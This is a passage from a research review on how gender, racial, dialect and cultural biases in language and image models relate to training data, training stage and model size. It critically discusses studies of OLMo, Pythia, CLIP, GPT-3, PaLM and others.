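Correlation measures how close the points lie to a line, so it doesn't give the line's intercept a or slope b. Models A, B and C all have a correlation of 1, but their slopes are 1, 2 and 0.5. A model that lowered women's share by 10 points in every occupation would also have a correlation of 1, with b equal to 1 and a equal to −10 points. For CLIP, even the slope wouldn't show whether the model amplifies the bias, because the model's bias is a difference in similarity and the data's bias is a percentage.

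The remaining 30% to 40% does not measure amplification either, because some of it may be sampling error. Girrbach and colleagues generated up to 100 usable pictures for each word, which leaves a standard error of about 5 points when the true share is 50%. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. Indirect associations may also contribute. If "toolbox" often appears with men and "mechanic" often appears with "toolbox", a model may link mechanics with men even without pictures of male mechanics. Girrbach and colleagues list amplification as another possibility but did not separate it from these other explanations.

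A high correlation also can't prove that the counted data caused the bias. Counts from LAION-400M predicted the output of two versions of Stable Diffusion about as well as they predicted CLIP's, even though both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B instead. The two datasets come from the same kind of web pages and presumably have similar skews, so counts from one web corpus may predict the biases of a model trained on another. To show cause, researchers have to change the data, as in the experiment that swapped pronouns in Pythia's training text.

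The correlations make it very likely that gender bias in these models is related to the training data, and they show that direct counts capture a large part of the pattern.

### Groups that are actually rare

Almost all the evidence so far concerns women, who are a majority in some occupations and common in every corpus. Girrbach and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

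The skews in the data were nevertheless large for some of the smaller groups. People who looked Middle Eastern made up only a small fraction of the people in the dataset, but their share was about three times as high in images whose captions contained one of 63 words related to crime. For Black people, the share was about one and a half times as high as in the dataset overall, and for White people it was 22% lower. The race labels are less certain than the gender labels, because two people who labelled the same pictures agreed only moderately about race. We do not know from these figures whether models trained on the dataset strengthen its association between Middle Eastern people and crime.

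Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, came closer to testing rare groups in text. They asked OLMo 7B to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably liked to eat or was probably wearing. They generated 300 completions per culture for each topic, and searched Dolma for every food and item of clothing in the completions. They classified an item, such as "miso soup", as memorised for a culture if the documents mentioning it were linked to that culture unusually often, compared with the other cultures for which the model had produced it.

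The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. Cultures with more documents in Dolma tended to have more memorised items (a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). Items that the model named for more than half of all cultures, such as chicken or a T-shirt, made up 79% of responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorised items made up only 4% of responses about food and 1% of those about clothing.

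The model also attributed typical items from more common cultures to rarer ones. For example, it associated kimonos with Japan but produced them in answers about South Koreans too. The more documents about food or clothing a culture had in Dolma, the more often its memorised items appeared in answers about other cultures. This is the clearest evidence of majority substitution for groups that are rare in a pretraining corpus.

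Memorised foods made up about 42% of the answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Li and colleagues treat memorised items as desirable because they come from real documents about the culture. But such items can still be stereotypes, since a Mexican neighbour does not necessarily eat Mexican food every night. In that sense, the answers were more stereotyped for Mexico, the better-known culture. The answers for Trinidad, the rarer one, were bland but would often be right, since people there also wear T-shirts.

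This result is evidence against the idea that a few mentions will dominate what a model writes about a rare group, but it doesn't rule it out. The sampling rule allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which may have excluded some rare dishes. Li and colleagues also didn't measure amplification, because they didn't compare how often an item appears in a culture's documents with how often it appears in the model's answers. And a model has plenty of general material to draw on when it writes about food and clothing, but not when it writes about what a small ethnic group is known for.

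## Checkpoint studies: when bias appears and what later training does

Researchers can find out whether a finished model's skew appeared early in pretraining or in the last round of tuning by giving every saved checkpoint the same test and seeing when the score changes. The pronoun-swapping experiment on Pythia relied on pretraining checkpoints, and the OLMo models also have checkpoints from later stages of training.

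OLMo 2 starts with pretraining, followed by mid-training, a much shorter phase on more carefully chosen text. Post-training then has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers software can check.

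### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from several families of models. These included 92 from OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and others from versions with 7 and 13 billion. They used StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs of sentences. A pair counts towards the bias score if

log P(stereotyped) / bytes > log P(other) / bytes

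P is the probability of the whole sentence, and the number of bytes is roughly its length in characters. Without the division by bytes, the comparison would usually favor the shorter sentence.

| OLMo 2 1B | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% |
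| After SFT | 59.1% |
| After DPO | 59.9% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquires its bias in the first 130,000 steps. Almost two thirds of the rise in the bias score came by step 10,000. After step 130,000 the score rose by less than two points, and post-training did not change it. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B showed a similar pattern.

Before any training, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs but only 21% of the religion pairs. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, so these preferences presumably come from how the tokenizer splits words. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had doubled to 43%, but someone who saw only that final figure might think the model resisted religious stereotypes.

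This matters for rare groups, because the two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs item usually differ in the group they name. If one name is much rarer, the model will tend to give the sentence containing it a lower probability, whatever the sentence claims. A score below 50% can therefore hide a stereotype about the rarer group.

The team also tried BBQ, a test of multiple-choice questions about people. The 1B and 7B models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Their bias scores were close to zero, probably because the models often picked a letter regardless of the question.

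### Whether the bias follows the corpus

To compare the models' preferences with their training data, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the corpus links the words in each test item. For a group word u and a trait word v, they used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [(c(u, v) + 1) × M / ((c(u) + 1) × (c(v) + 1))]

M is the number of words in the corpus sample, c(u) and c(v) are the counts of u and v, and c(u, v) is the number of times v appears within 40 words of u. The corpus leans towards a stereotype if the stereotyped trait has a higher PMI than its opposite.

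Suppose that, in a billion words, "Italy" appears 100,000 times, "lazy" 20,000 times and "diligent" 5,000 times. "Lazy" appears near "Italy" 60 times and "diligent" 12 times, a factor of five. But "lazy" is four times as common overall, so its link with "Italy" is only 1.25 times as strong. The formula adds one to every count, which lowers this ratio to about 1.17, so the difference in PMI is about 0.23.

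These differences did not correlate with the models' preferences before training. From step 2,000 onwards the correlation was significant for both models and both tests, even after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2 1B it rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. This is good evidence that the models learn stereotypes from the text along with the rest of the language, but a correlation can't show whether they amplify those stereotypes.

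The measure is also unreliable for the rarest groups. If a group's name never appears near "lazy" or "diligent", both joint counts are zero and the name's frequency cancels out. The difference in PMI then depends only on how common the two trait words are. Here it would be −2, as if the corpus linked the group with diligence. The controls for word frequency should remove most of this error, but there would still be no evidence of which trait the corpus links with the group.

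### Ten seeds

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training documents, so two models with the same design and data can still differ. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their seeds. They also compared 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe. The table gives the spread of final scores on CrowS-Pairs, in percentage points.

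| Category | Pairs | Range across seeds | Standard deviation, seeds | Standard deviation, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Disability | 65 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Nationality | 216 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 320 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The score for physical appearance varied by 19.4 points across seeds, although the overall score varied by only 3.9. But physical appearance has just 72 pairs, so 19.4 points is 14 pairs. If every pair were an independent coin toss with a 57% chance of a stereotyped result, the standard deviation would be 5.8 points, almost exactly the standard deviation across seeds. The large range may therefore be due more to the small number of pairs than to any special instability in how models learn to describe people's looks.

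If two models are each trained once, a difference between them of up to about 16 points on physical appearance, or about 3.4 points on the whole test, could easily come from the random seeds alone. A single small group would usually have far fewer than 72 pairs. With ten pairs, each pair counts for 10 points, so a model could appear to gain or lose a prejudice because its preference flipped on one pair. Reliable results for such a group would need many more test items and several training runs.

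A developer can't get around this by choosing a good seed. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' rankings changed during training.

### Twenty-five data recipes

The recipes made little difference in several categories. Changing the corpus moved the physical-appearance score less than changing the seed did. Gender is the clearest exception, with scores that varied about twice as much across recipes as across seeds.

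Quality filtering had inconsistent effects. When the researchers compared models trained on a full corpus with models trained on the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, the CrowS-Pairs score was 3.70 points higher for a mixture of Falcon and Common Crawl text but 1.85 points lower for a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, filtering raised both scores, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a filter depends on the corpus. That may be so, but each recipe had only one training run, and most of these differences are no larger than two seeds could produce. (The seed figures come from a smaller model of another family, so this comparison is rough.)

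One filter, which kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational, had a larger effect. The model trained on this subset scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.2% for the model trained on the full corpus, but its StereoSet score was only two points lower. Removing Reddit from another corpus, Dolma, brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

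### Looking inside the models

A stable score could hide changes in how a model produces it. Yahia and colleagues looked for such changes with activation patching, which tests what parts of a network an association depends on. They ran models on pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". Each sentence went through three runs:

1. In the clean run, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.
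2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Italy", so that the model had less information about the group.
3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the clean activations at one token and one layer.

The share of the original preference that returns is

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the average gap in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and the other one. For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the gap was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 with the noise. Restoring the group word at the first layer recovered 70% of that difference.

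The pattern of recovery across layers was similar before and after post-training in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The team also transplanted activations from each base model into its tuned version, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the transplants worked about as well as the model's own activations. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences only modestly, and the direction varied by model. For professions, the gap grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

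So post-training left the mechanism behind these preferences mostly intact, as we might expect when it barely changes the parameters. However, the noise removed only 40% of OLMo 2's gender gap and 29% of Pythia's. Either the group word was still partly recoverable by the model, or much of the measured "stereotype" is unrelated to the group, perhaps because the stereotyped word is simply more likely. The researchers infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. They show that ordinary post-training doesn't remove these preferences, but they didn't test post-training designed to remove them.

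### A shift in OLMo 3's stories

Post-training had a much larger effect in another study. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt did not specify the worker's gender. Another model labelled the worker in each of these stories as male, female or unclear. On stories where the prompt had stated the gender, its labels were correct 90.5% of the time.

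After every stage of post-training, the model was more likely than the base model to make the workers in its stories women. The next table converts the odds ratios into the share of workers who are women, for three hypothetical occupations where the base model's share is 5%, 50% or 80%.

| Stage | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% interval | From 5% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
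| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 11% | 70% | 90% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 13% | 73% | 92% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 14% | 76% | 93% |

The three intervals overlap heavily, so the study doesn't establish that each stage added to the one before. The prompts also changed after the base model, as in the study of OLMo 7B by Thaler and colleagues. Here, the base model was given the opening of a story, while the later models were asked to write one. Some of the factor of 2.31 could come from this difference.

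The occupational stereotypes remained. Over all four checkpoints, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the models portrayed workers as women more often than US labour statistics suggest, and post-training widened this gap. OLMo 7B had moved in the same direction. It first wrote about women less often than they appear in its corpus, Dolma, and later more often.

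Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used for SFT. These contained 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, so 51.9% were female. If the model had copied that balance, an occupation at 50% female would have moved to about 52%, not 70%. The examples that mention the occupations mostly refer to men, so copying those would have lowered the female share.

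The tuning data could still be responsible in ways these counts miss. The team labelled each worker's gender from the user's side of the examples, but SFT mainly teaches a model to produce the assistant's side. A few thousand stories with female leads could also teach the model to favour female leads when it writes stories, while hardly changing the total for 2.1 million examples. The team did not count words in the DPO or RLVR data. The result is a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from the overall balance of words in its data.

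When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women varied more in content than its stories about men. Post-training reversed this by making the stories about men much more varied, while having little lasting effect on those about women. An audit that only counted how often women appeared would have missed this difference, which largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

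### How both results can be right

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed little, while Gadhia and colleagues found that it roughly tripled the odds of a female character. They studied different generations of OLMo, but the difference between their tests could by itself explain the disagreement.

Suppose post-training triples the odds that a model describes a woman, whatever the occupation. Nurses might go from 80% women to 92%, and mechanics from 5% to 14%. The share of women rises in every occupation, but the ratio between the odds for nurses and for mechanics stays the same. A general shift towards women would hardly affect the StereoSet score, because both sentences of a pair describe the same person or group and differ in the trait. In CrowS-Pairs, the shift would favour the stereotyped sentence when the stereotype is about women and the other sentence when it is about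 men, so the effects could mostly cancel out.

The stories measure how often a group appears by default, and the sentence pairs measure what the model associates with a group once the text names it. Post-training can change the default without weakening the associations. An assistant might learn to include a small ethnic group in more of its stories and still portray them as smugglers. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would check this explanation directly, but nobody has done so yet.

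### Whether tuning can remove an inherited skew

Older research asked whether a bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning for a narrower task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for two tasks, recognising people's occupations from their biographies and detecting toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they weakened the model's biases by removing the gender direction from its word representations, adding random noise, or replacing all its parameters with random ones.

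Debiasing the pretrained model did little to change the finished classifiers. However strongly the team debiased it, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to correctly classify a surgeon's biography if it used "he" rather than "she". The fine-tuning data predicted such gaps far better than the biases in the pretrained model did.

Fixing the fine-tuning data didn't work either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation barely changed the gaps. In the toxicity task, the researchers deleted every comment that contained words such as "gay", but the pretrained model still treated the word as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. Only a model without pretraining lost the bias, and a few mentions in the fine-tuning data were enough to bring it back. Either pretraining or fine-tuning data can therefore produce a skew, so fixing only one may not remove it. Steed and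 colleagues studied classifiers, so their results may not carry over to models that write text.

In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) separate two sources of imbalance for rare image categories. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on image sets with a few common classes and many rare ones. They call the unevenness of these new images "data imbalance" and the unevenness a model inherited from pretraining "parameter imbalance". They had to estimate parameter imbalance from the model's behaviour because the pretraining data were unavailable.

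The standard remedy for data imbalance is logit adjustment, which in effect divides the model's probability for each class by that class's share of the training data:

adjusted score ∝ P(class | image) / P(class in training data)

Suppose a model trained on ten kitchens for every pantry gives a picture a 60% chance of being a kitchen and a 40% chance of being a pantry. The adjustment divides the kitchen's score by ten relative to the pantry's, which raises the pantry's probability to 87%.

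This adjustment worked well for classes that were rare only in the new images. Classes that were rare in both the new images and the pretraining data did worst. The adjustment lowered accuracy for classes that were common in the new images but rare in pretraining. Adding the estimated pretraining shares to the training adjustment gave almost no further benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which saw few dogs in pretraining may recognise only some of a dog's features, such as its head, and raising the score for "dog" can't supply the missing ones.

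Fine-tuning reduced the inherited differences. On a set of pictures of places, the three versions of CLIP differed by 10 to 12 points in average per-class accuracy before fine-tuning and by 3 to 4 points afterwards. Correcting the original and fine-tuned models separately and then combining their outputs also improved accuracy on rare classes somewhat. These results concern accuracy on images, but they suggest why a balanced tuning set might not be enough for a group that barely appeared in the pretraining data.

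### Dialect bias under preference training

Prejudice about a dialect offers a harder test for post-training, because the text never names the group. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. After each one, they measured the probability of words for personality traits:

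association = average of log [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

A positive value means the model links the trait more with African American English. They called this covert bias and compared it with overt bias, measured with explicit words such as "Black" and "White".

Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Researchers then trained the model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using three methods. This covert pattern remained after all three, though overt bias changed more easily. Using other preference datasets, or making three passes through the data instead of one, made little difference. Mistral 7B began with a different pattern and also kept it.

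Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations even harder to change. DPO without prior fine-tuning raised the average association by 0.175, which means that the probability of a typical trait after African American English, relative to its probability after Standard American English, rose by about 19%. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the average rose by only 0.053, or about 5%. Neither shift corrected the pattern of associations. When the researchers translated the preference data into African American English, the associations again moved towards that dialect but kept their overall pattern.

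Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3, which had far more post-training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike. But Barnhart and colleagues conclude that it had replaced one bias with another, because it linked nearly all the traits with Standard American English.

Their own training, like the fine-tuning of CLIP, updated only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones frozen. This may explain some of the bias's persistence in both studies, and full training might change more. The preference data were also about helpfulness and harmlessness in general. People who compare two answers for harmfulness are unlikely to notice that a model is biased against a speaker's dialect, so training on their choices does little to reduce that bias.

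## Size comparisons: whether larger models are more biased

Larger models might be less biased than smaller ones or more biased, and there are good arguments for both. Larger models learn rare facts better, so they should need to fall back less on the majority's pattern. They also rely less on shortcuts. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of whether a model wrongly concludes that one sentence follows from another just because they share many words. The largest version of BERT did 23 percentage points better on this test than the smallest. If a person's gender is a similar shortcut, larger models might use it less.

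But a larger model also fits its training text more closely, including faint stereotypes that a smaller one would not learn. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that models ten times as large memorised roughly 19% more of their training data.

Both effects can come from the same learning. In the example of the small group whose 500 documents mostly concern a smuggling trial, a small model that has learned nothing about the group might mention smuggling 2% of the time, as it does for people in general. A medium-sized model might mention it 30% of the time and a large one 58%. The large model has learned the most about the group and stereotypes it the most, yet its rate is still just below the 60% in its corpus. Bias can therefore grow with size because larger models reproduce the associations in their training data more fully, without amplifying them.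 Most size comparisons can't distinguish this from amplification because the researchers didn't measure the association in the training data.

Much of the evidence is also old. Until the 2026 study described below, these comparisons used models designed between 2018 and 2023, most of which are very small by current standards.

### Fewer errors, but more of them stereotyped

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found that bias rose or fell with model size in the same models, depending on how it was measured. They tested two or three sizes each of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters. In the first test, RoBERTa and T5 filled in the missing word at the start of sentences such as "___ worked as a nurse". They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", after correcting for how likely the model was to choose each pronoun when the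 occupation was also blank. Larger models more strongly favoured the pronoun that matches US employment statistics.

The second test, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "he" or "she" will need more time. The pronoun refers to the engineer both times, so a model that gets only one of the two right has made a gender error. The error is stereotyped if the model fails on "she" and anti-stereotyped if it fails on "he". Larger models made fewer errors overall and fewer gender errors, but stereotyped errors made up 17% of all errors for the smallest DeBERTa and 41% for the largest.

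The next table shows how both results can be true. It uses DeBERTa's real percentages and invented error totals.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 300 | 100 |
| Errors on both sentences of a pair | 240 | 59 |
| Stereotyped gender errors | 51 | 41 |
| Anti-stereotyped gender errors | 9 | 0 |
| Stereotyped share of all errors | 17% | 41% |

As a model improves, it probably first stops making errors unrelated to stereotypes, and the ones that remain are mostly on sentences where the stereotype leads to the wrong answer. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased. A user would probably care more about the number of stereotyped errors, which falls from 51 to 41 in this example. In the real models, that number could have risen or fallen. Gender errors became rarer, so the largest DeBERTa must have made less than half as many errors as the smallest,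 but the number of stereotyped errors fell only if the total dropped by about 59% or more.

### When the trend depends on the corpus

Ali and colleagues trained BERT from scratch at four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 8,000 steps on English Wikipedia, a large collection of Common Crawl text, or both. They then looked at how three measures changed with model size.

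| Measure | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations | Rose slightly | Fell | No consistent trend |
| Negative words in sentences about some 50 identity groups | Generally rose | Generally rose | Generally rose |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic, after fine-tuning | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The first row is the clearest evidence that size has no fixed effect on bias, since larger models of the same design were more biased on one corpus and less biased on another. However, the team trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, so a slight trend such as the one on Wikipedia could be due to the random seed.

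Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia had this effect because most of its biographies are about men and it links some occupations more strongly with male pronouns. The evidence for this is weak, since only two of the ten occupations they list, "professor" and "teacher", appeared with male pronouns significantly more in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. Their measure also corrects for a model's general preference for "he", so the effect of having more men in the text overall should mostly cancel out.

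Larger models may use more negative words partly because they are more capable. A small, barely trained model might complete a sentence about deaf people with vague, neutral words, while a larger one uses adjectives, some of them negative. The team measured only negative sentiment, so we don't know whether larger models also used more positive words. The training corpus clearly matters too. Models trained on Common Crawl produced the most negative completions, and sentences about nearly all the groups were more negative in Common Crawl than in Wikipedia.

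After fine-tuning, larger models raised fewer false alarms and treated the groups more equally. But "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" still triggered unusually many false alarms at every size, which fits the earlier finding that a classifier's biases depend heavily on its fine-tuning data.

### Questions without a right answer

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from 2022, included questions whose context doesn't settle the answer, such as those in BBQ. McKenzie and colleagues report that larger language models showed more bias on these questions against particular genders, religions, races, ethnicities and nationalities. They attribute this to imitation, because human text is skewed and larger models reproduce its patterns more faithfully. Ali and colleagues note that bias could fall with size on narrow, unambiguous prompts.

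A small model can also look unbiased because it doesn't understand the question. Suppose that models choose the stereotyped answer 70% of the time when they understand a question and pick between two answers at random otherwise. A small model that understands 20% of the questions will give the stereotyped answer 54% of the time, and a large one that understands 90% will give it 68% of the time. The distance from an even split grows from 4 points to 18. The underlying association is equally strong in both models, but people who use the large one will see more stereotyped answers.

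Trends like this can reverse at larger sizes. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. On 7 of the 11 winning tasks, performance started to improve again in the PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. None of these tasks measured social bias, but the reversals are a good reason not to assume that a trend among smaller models will continue.

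### Open and hidden prejudice

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared overt and covert stereotypes about African Americans in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. As in the study by Barnhart and colleagues, the covert test compared the probabilities that models assigned to traits after tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. It used both translated pairs of tweets and unrelated tweets in each dialect.

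Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English. They showed weaker overt stereotypes about African Americans but stronger covert ones. The stronger covert stereotypes make sense for a dialect that is rare in pretraining data, because a model has to recognise the dialect before it can associate anything with it.

Dialect also affected the models' sentencing decisions in one test. The team told models that a person had committed murder, quoted a text by that person, and compared the probabilities of a life sentence and a death sentence. Overall, death was the more probable sentence for 27.7% of the texts in African American English and 22.8% of those in Standard American English. T5 as a whole did not follow this pattern because of its base version, but its larger versions did.

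Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but don't usually target prejudice about dialect. That may explain why models show less overt than covert prejudice, but not why the two moved in opposite directions as models grew, since the models within each family (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) were trained on the same data. The team also didn't measure how strongly the training text links the dialect with these traits.

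### Colours, where the truth is known

For most stereotypes, researchers have no agreed figure for how common the trait is. Reporting bias about everyday things is easier to study, because researchers can compare a model's answers with both the text and the world. Most bananas people see are yellow, but in Google's collection of digitised books "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

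Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models correct for what people leave unsaid. The models were better than word counts at estimating how plausible common but seldom mentioned events are. However, they overestimated very rare events, which amplified the bias in their training corpus. This result is compatible with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that models underestimate the probability of rare sentences.

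Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, had people rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. They compared these ratings with counts of phrases such as "green banana" in text and with the predictions of 14 models. The models reproduced the text's skew. For objects with one typical colour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text and 0.40 with people's ratings.

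The team also reports that models amplified it, by 5.23% for objects with one typical colour and 6.26% for objects with a few. For objects that can be any colour, there was a slight reduction of 0.21%. These figures are not changes in the share of bananas that a model calls green. They measure how much worse the model's colours match people's ratings than the text's colours do:

amplification = correlation of text with people − correlation of model with people

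The correlations are multiplied by 100, so 5.23% is a difference of about 0.05. A model could get this score by exaggerating "green" or by ranking the colours badly in some unrelated way. Results for the ALBERT model family suggest that the second explanation matters. On one-colour objects, the four sizes of ALBERT's first version matched people less closely than the text did, by 0.14, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01 from smallest to largest. The larger of two RoBERTa models matched people better than the text did. Weak models therefore account for much of the reported amplification.

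Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table shows their results for objects with one typical colour, with five worked examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 model sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | Correct colour | Correlation with text | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
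| Text counts alone | | 44% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% | 0.57 | 0.63 |

As GPT-3 grew, it matched both the text and the truth more closely, until the largest version, which matched the text slightly less closely but the truth even more so. PaLM matched the text less closely as it grew. Every GPT-3 model up to 6.7 billion parameters still matched the text better than it matched people, so a study limited to those sizes would have missed the change.

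The largest models overcame the bias only partly, and only when given worked examples. Without them, the largest GPT-3 was right 71% of the time and the largest PaLM 53%, and both models' answers still matched the skewed text better than they matched people's answers. The models already contained the knowledge, and the examples presumably made it clear that the question was about ordinary objects and not about what a writer might say next.

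The phrase counts are also an imperfect reference. They came from Google Books, not from the models' training data, and covered only colours that appear directly before an object. A sentence stating that bananas are yellow would not count, although a model could learn from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may simply be better at remembering such longer passages.

This matters for small groups because a large model can correct a skew only if its training data contains something that contradicts it. Many texts state or imply the usual colour of a banana, but a corpus may contain nothing that contradicts the smuggling story except general knowledge that most people anywhere are not smugglers. Most stereotypes exaggerate how likely something is, so correcting them requires judging what is likely rather than what is possible, and models may be weaker at this. Kauf, Ivanova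 and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop rather than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was more likely, such as a nanny tutoring a boy rather than a boy tutoring a nanny.

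### One group at a time, or two

The most recent evidence comes from *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, June 2026), which tested 19 open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 4, Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each question was asked in two ways. In the isolated setting, the model considers one group and answers yes or no, for instance whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative setting, it must choose between Mary and James. Neither version contains enough information to determine the right answer.

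Their measure, the parity gap, is

gap = average of (preference for one side − preference for the other)

A gap of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always favours the same side. In the comparative setting, preference is how often the model picks each side, averaged over both orders of the options. In the isolated setting, it is each side's share of the "yes" answers.

Comparisons produced much larger gaps, which can happen even if a model barely distinguishes between two people. For example, a model might say yes to Mary 90% of the time and to James 92% of the time, an isolated gap of about 0.01. If it always picks whoever seems slightly better when it has to choose, the comparative gap is 1. A forced choice can thus exaggerate a small preference, just as always picking the most likely word can.

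The effect of model size also depended on the setting. The next table gives the correlation between the number of parameters and the absolute size of the gender gap across 12 models from families with at least two sizes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Test | What the model judges | Two options compared | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Whether a sentence is odd | 0.69* | 0.68* |
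| RedditBias | Whether a sentence is odd | 0.71* | 0.46 |
| BBQ | Who an ambiguous story is about | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit | 0.82* | 0.02 |
| DecodingTrust | Who wrote a toxic sentence | 0.33 | −0.35 |

Across gender, race and religion, 9 of 15 correlations were significant in the comparative setting, but only 1 of 15 was significant in the isolated setting. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased when they have to compare groups. They suggest that larger models memorise more stereotypes and are better at reasoning towards a justification. The models reasoned step by step by default, and their comparative gaps were much smaller when they had to answer immediately.

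The absolute gap doesn't show which group a model favours, however, so a larger gap isn't always a stronger stereotype. In DiscrimEvalGen, which has the highest correlation in the table, the models favoured women. In StereoSet and RedditBias, a model counts as biased if it gives the less stereotyped sentence a lower probability. A larger model may score as more biased only because it better predicts which sentences people would find unusual.

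A model that always answers "A" gets a gap of exactly 0, because each side is option A in one of the two orders. Small models are more likely to do this (the smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular letters on BBQ), so part of the correlation could also come from larger models' greater ability to answer based on the content of the options.

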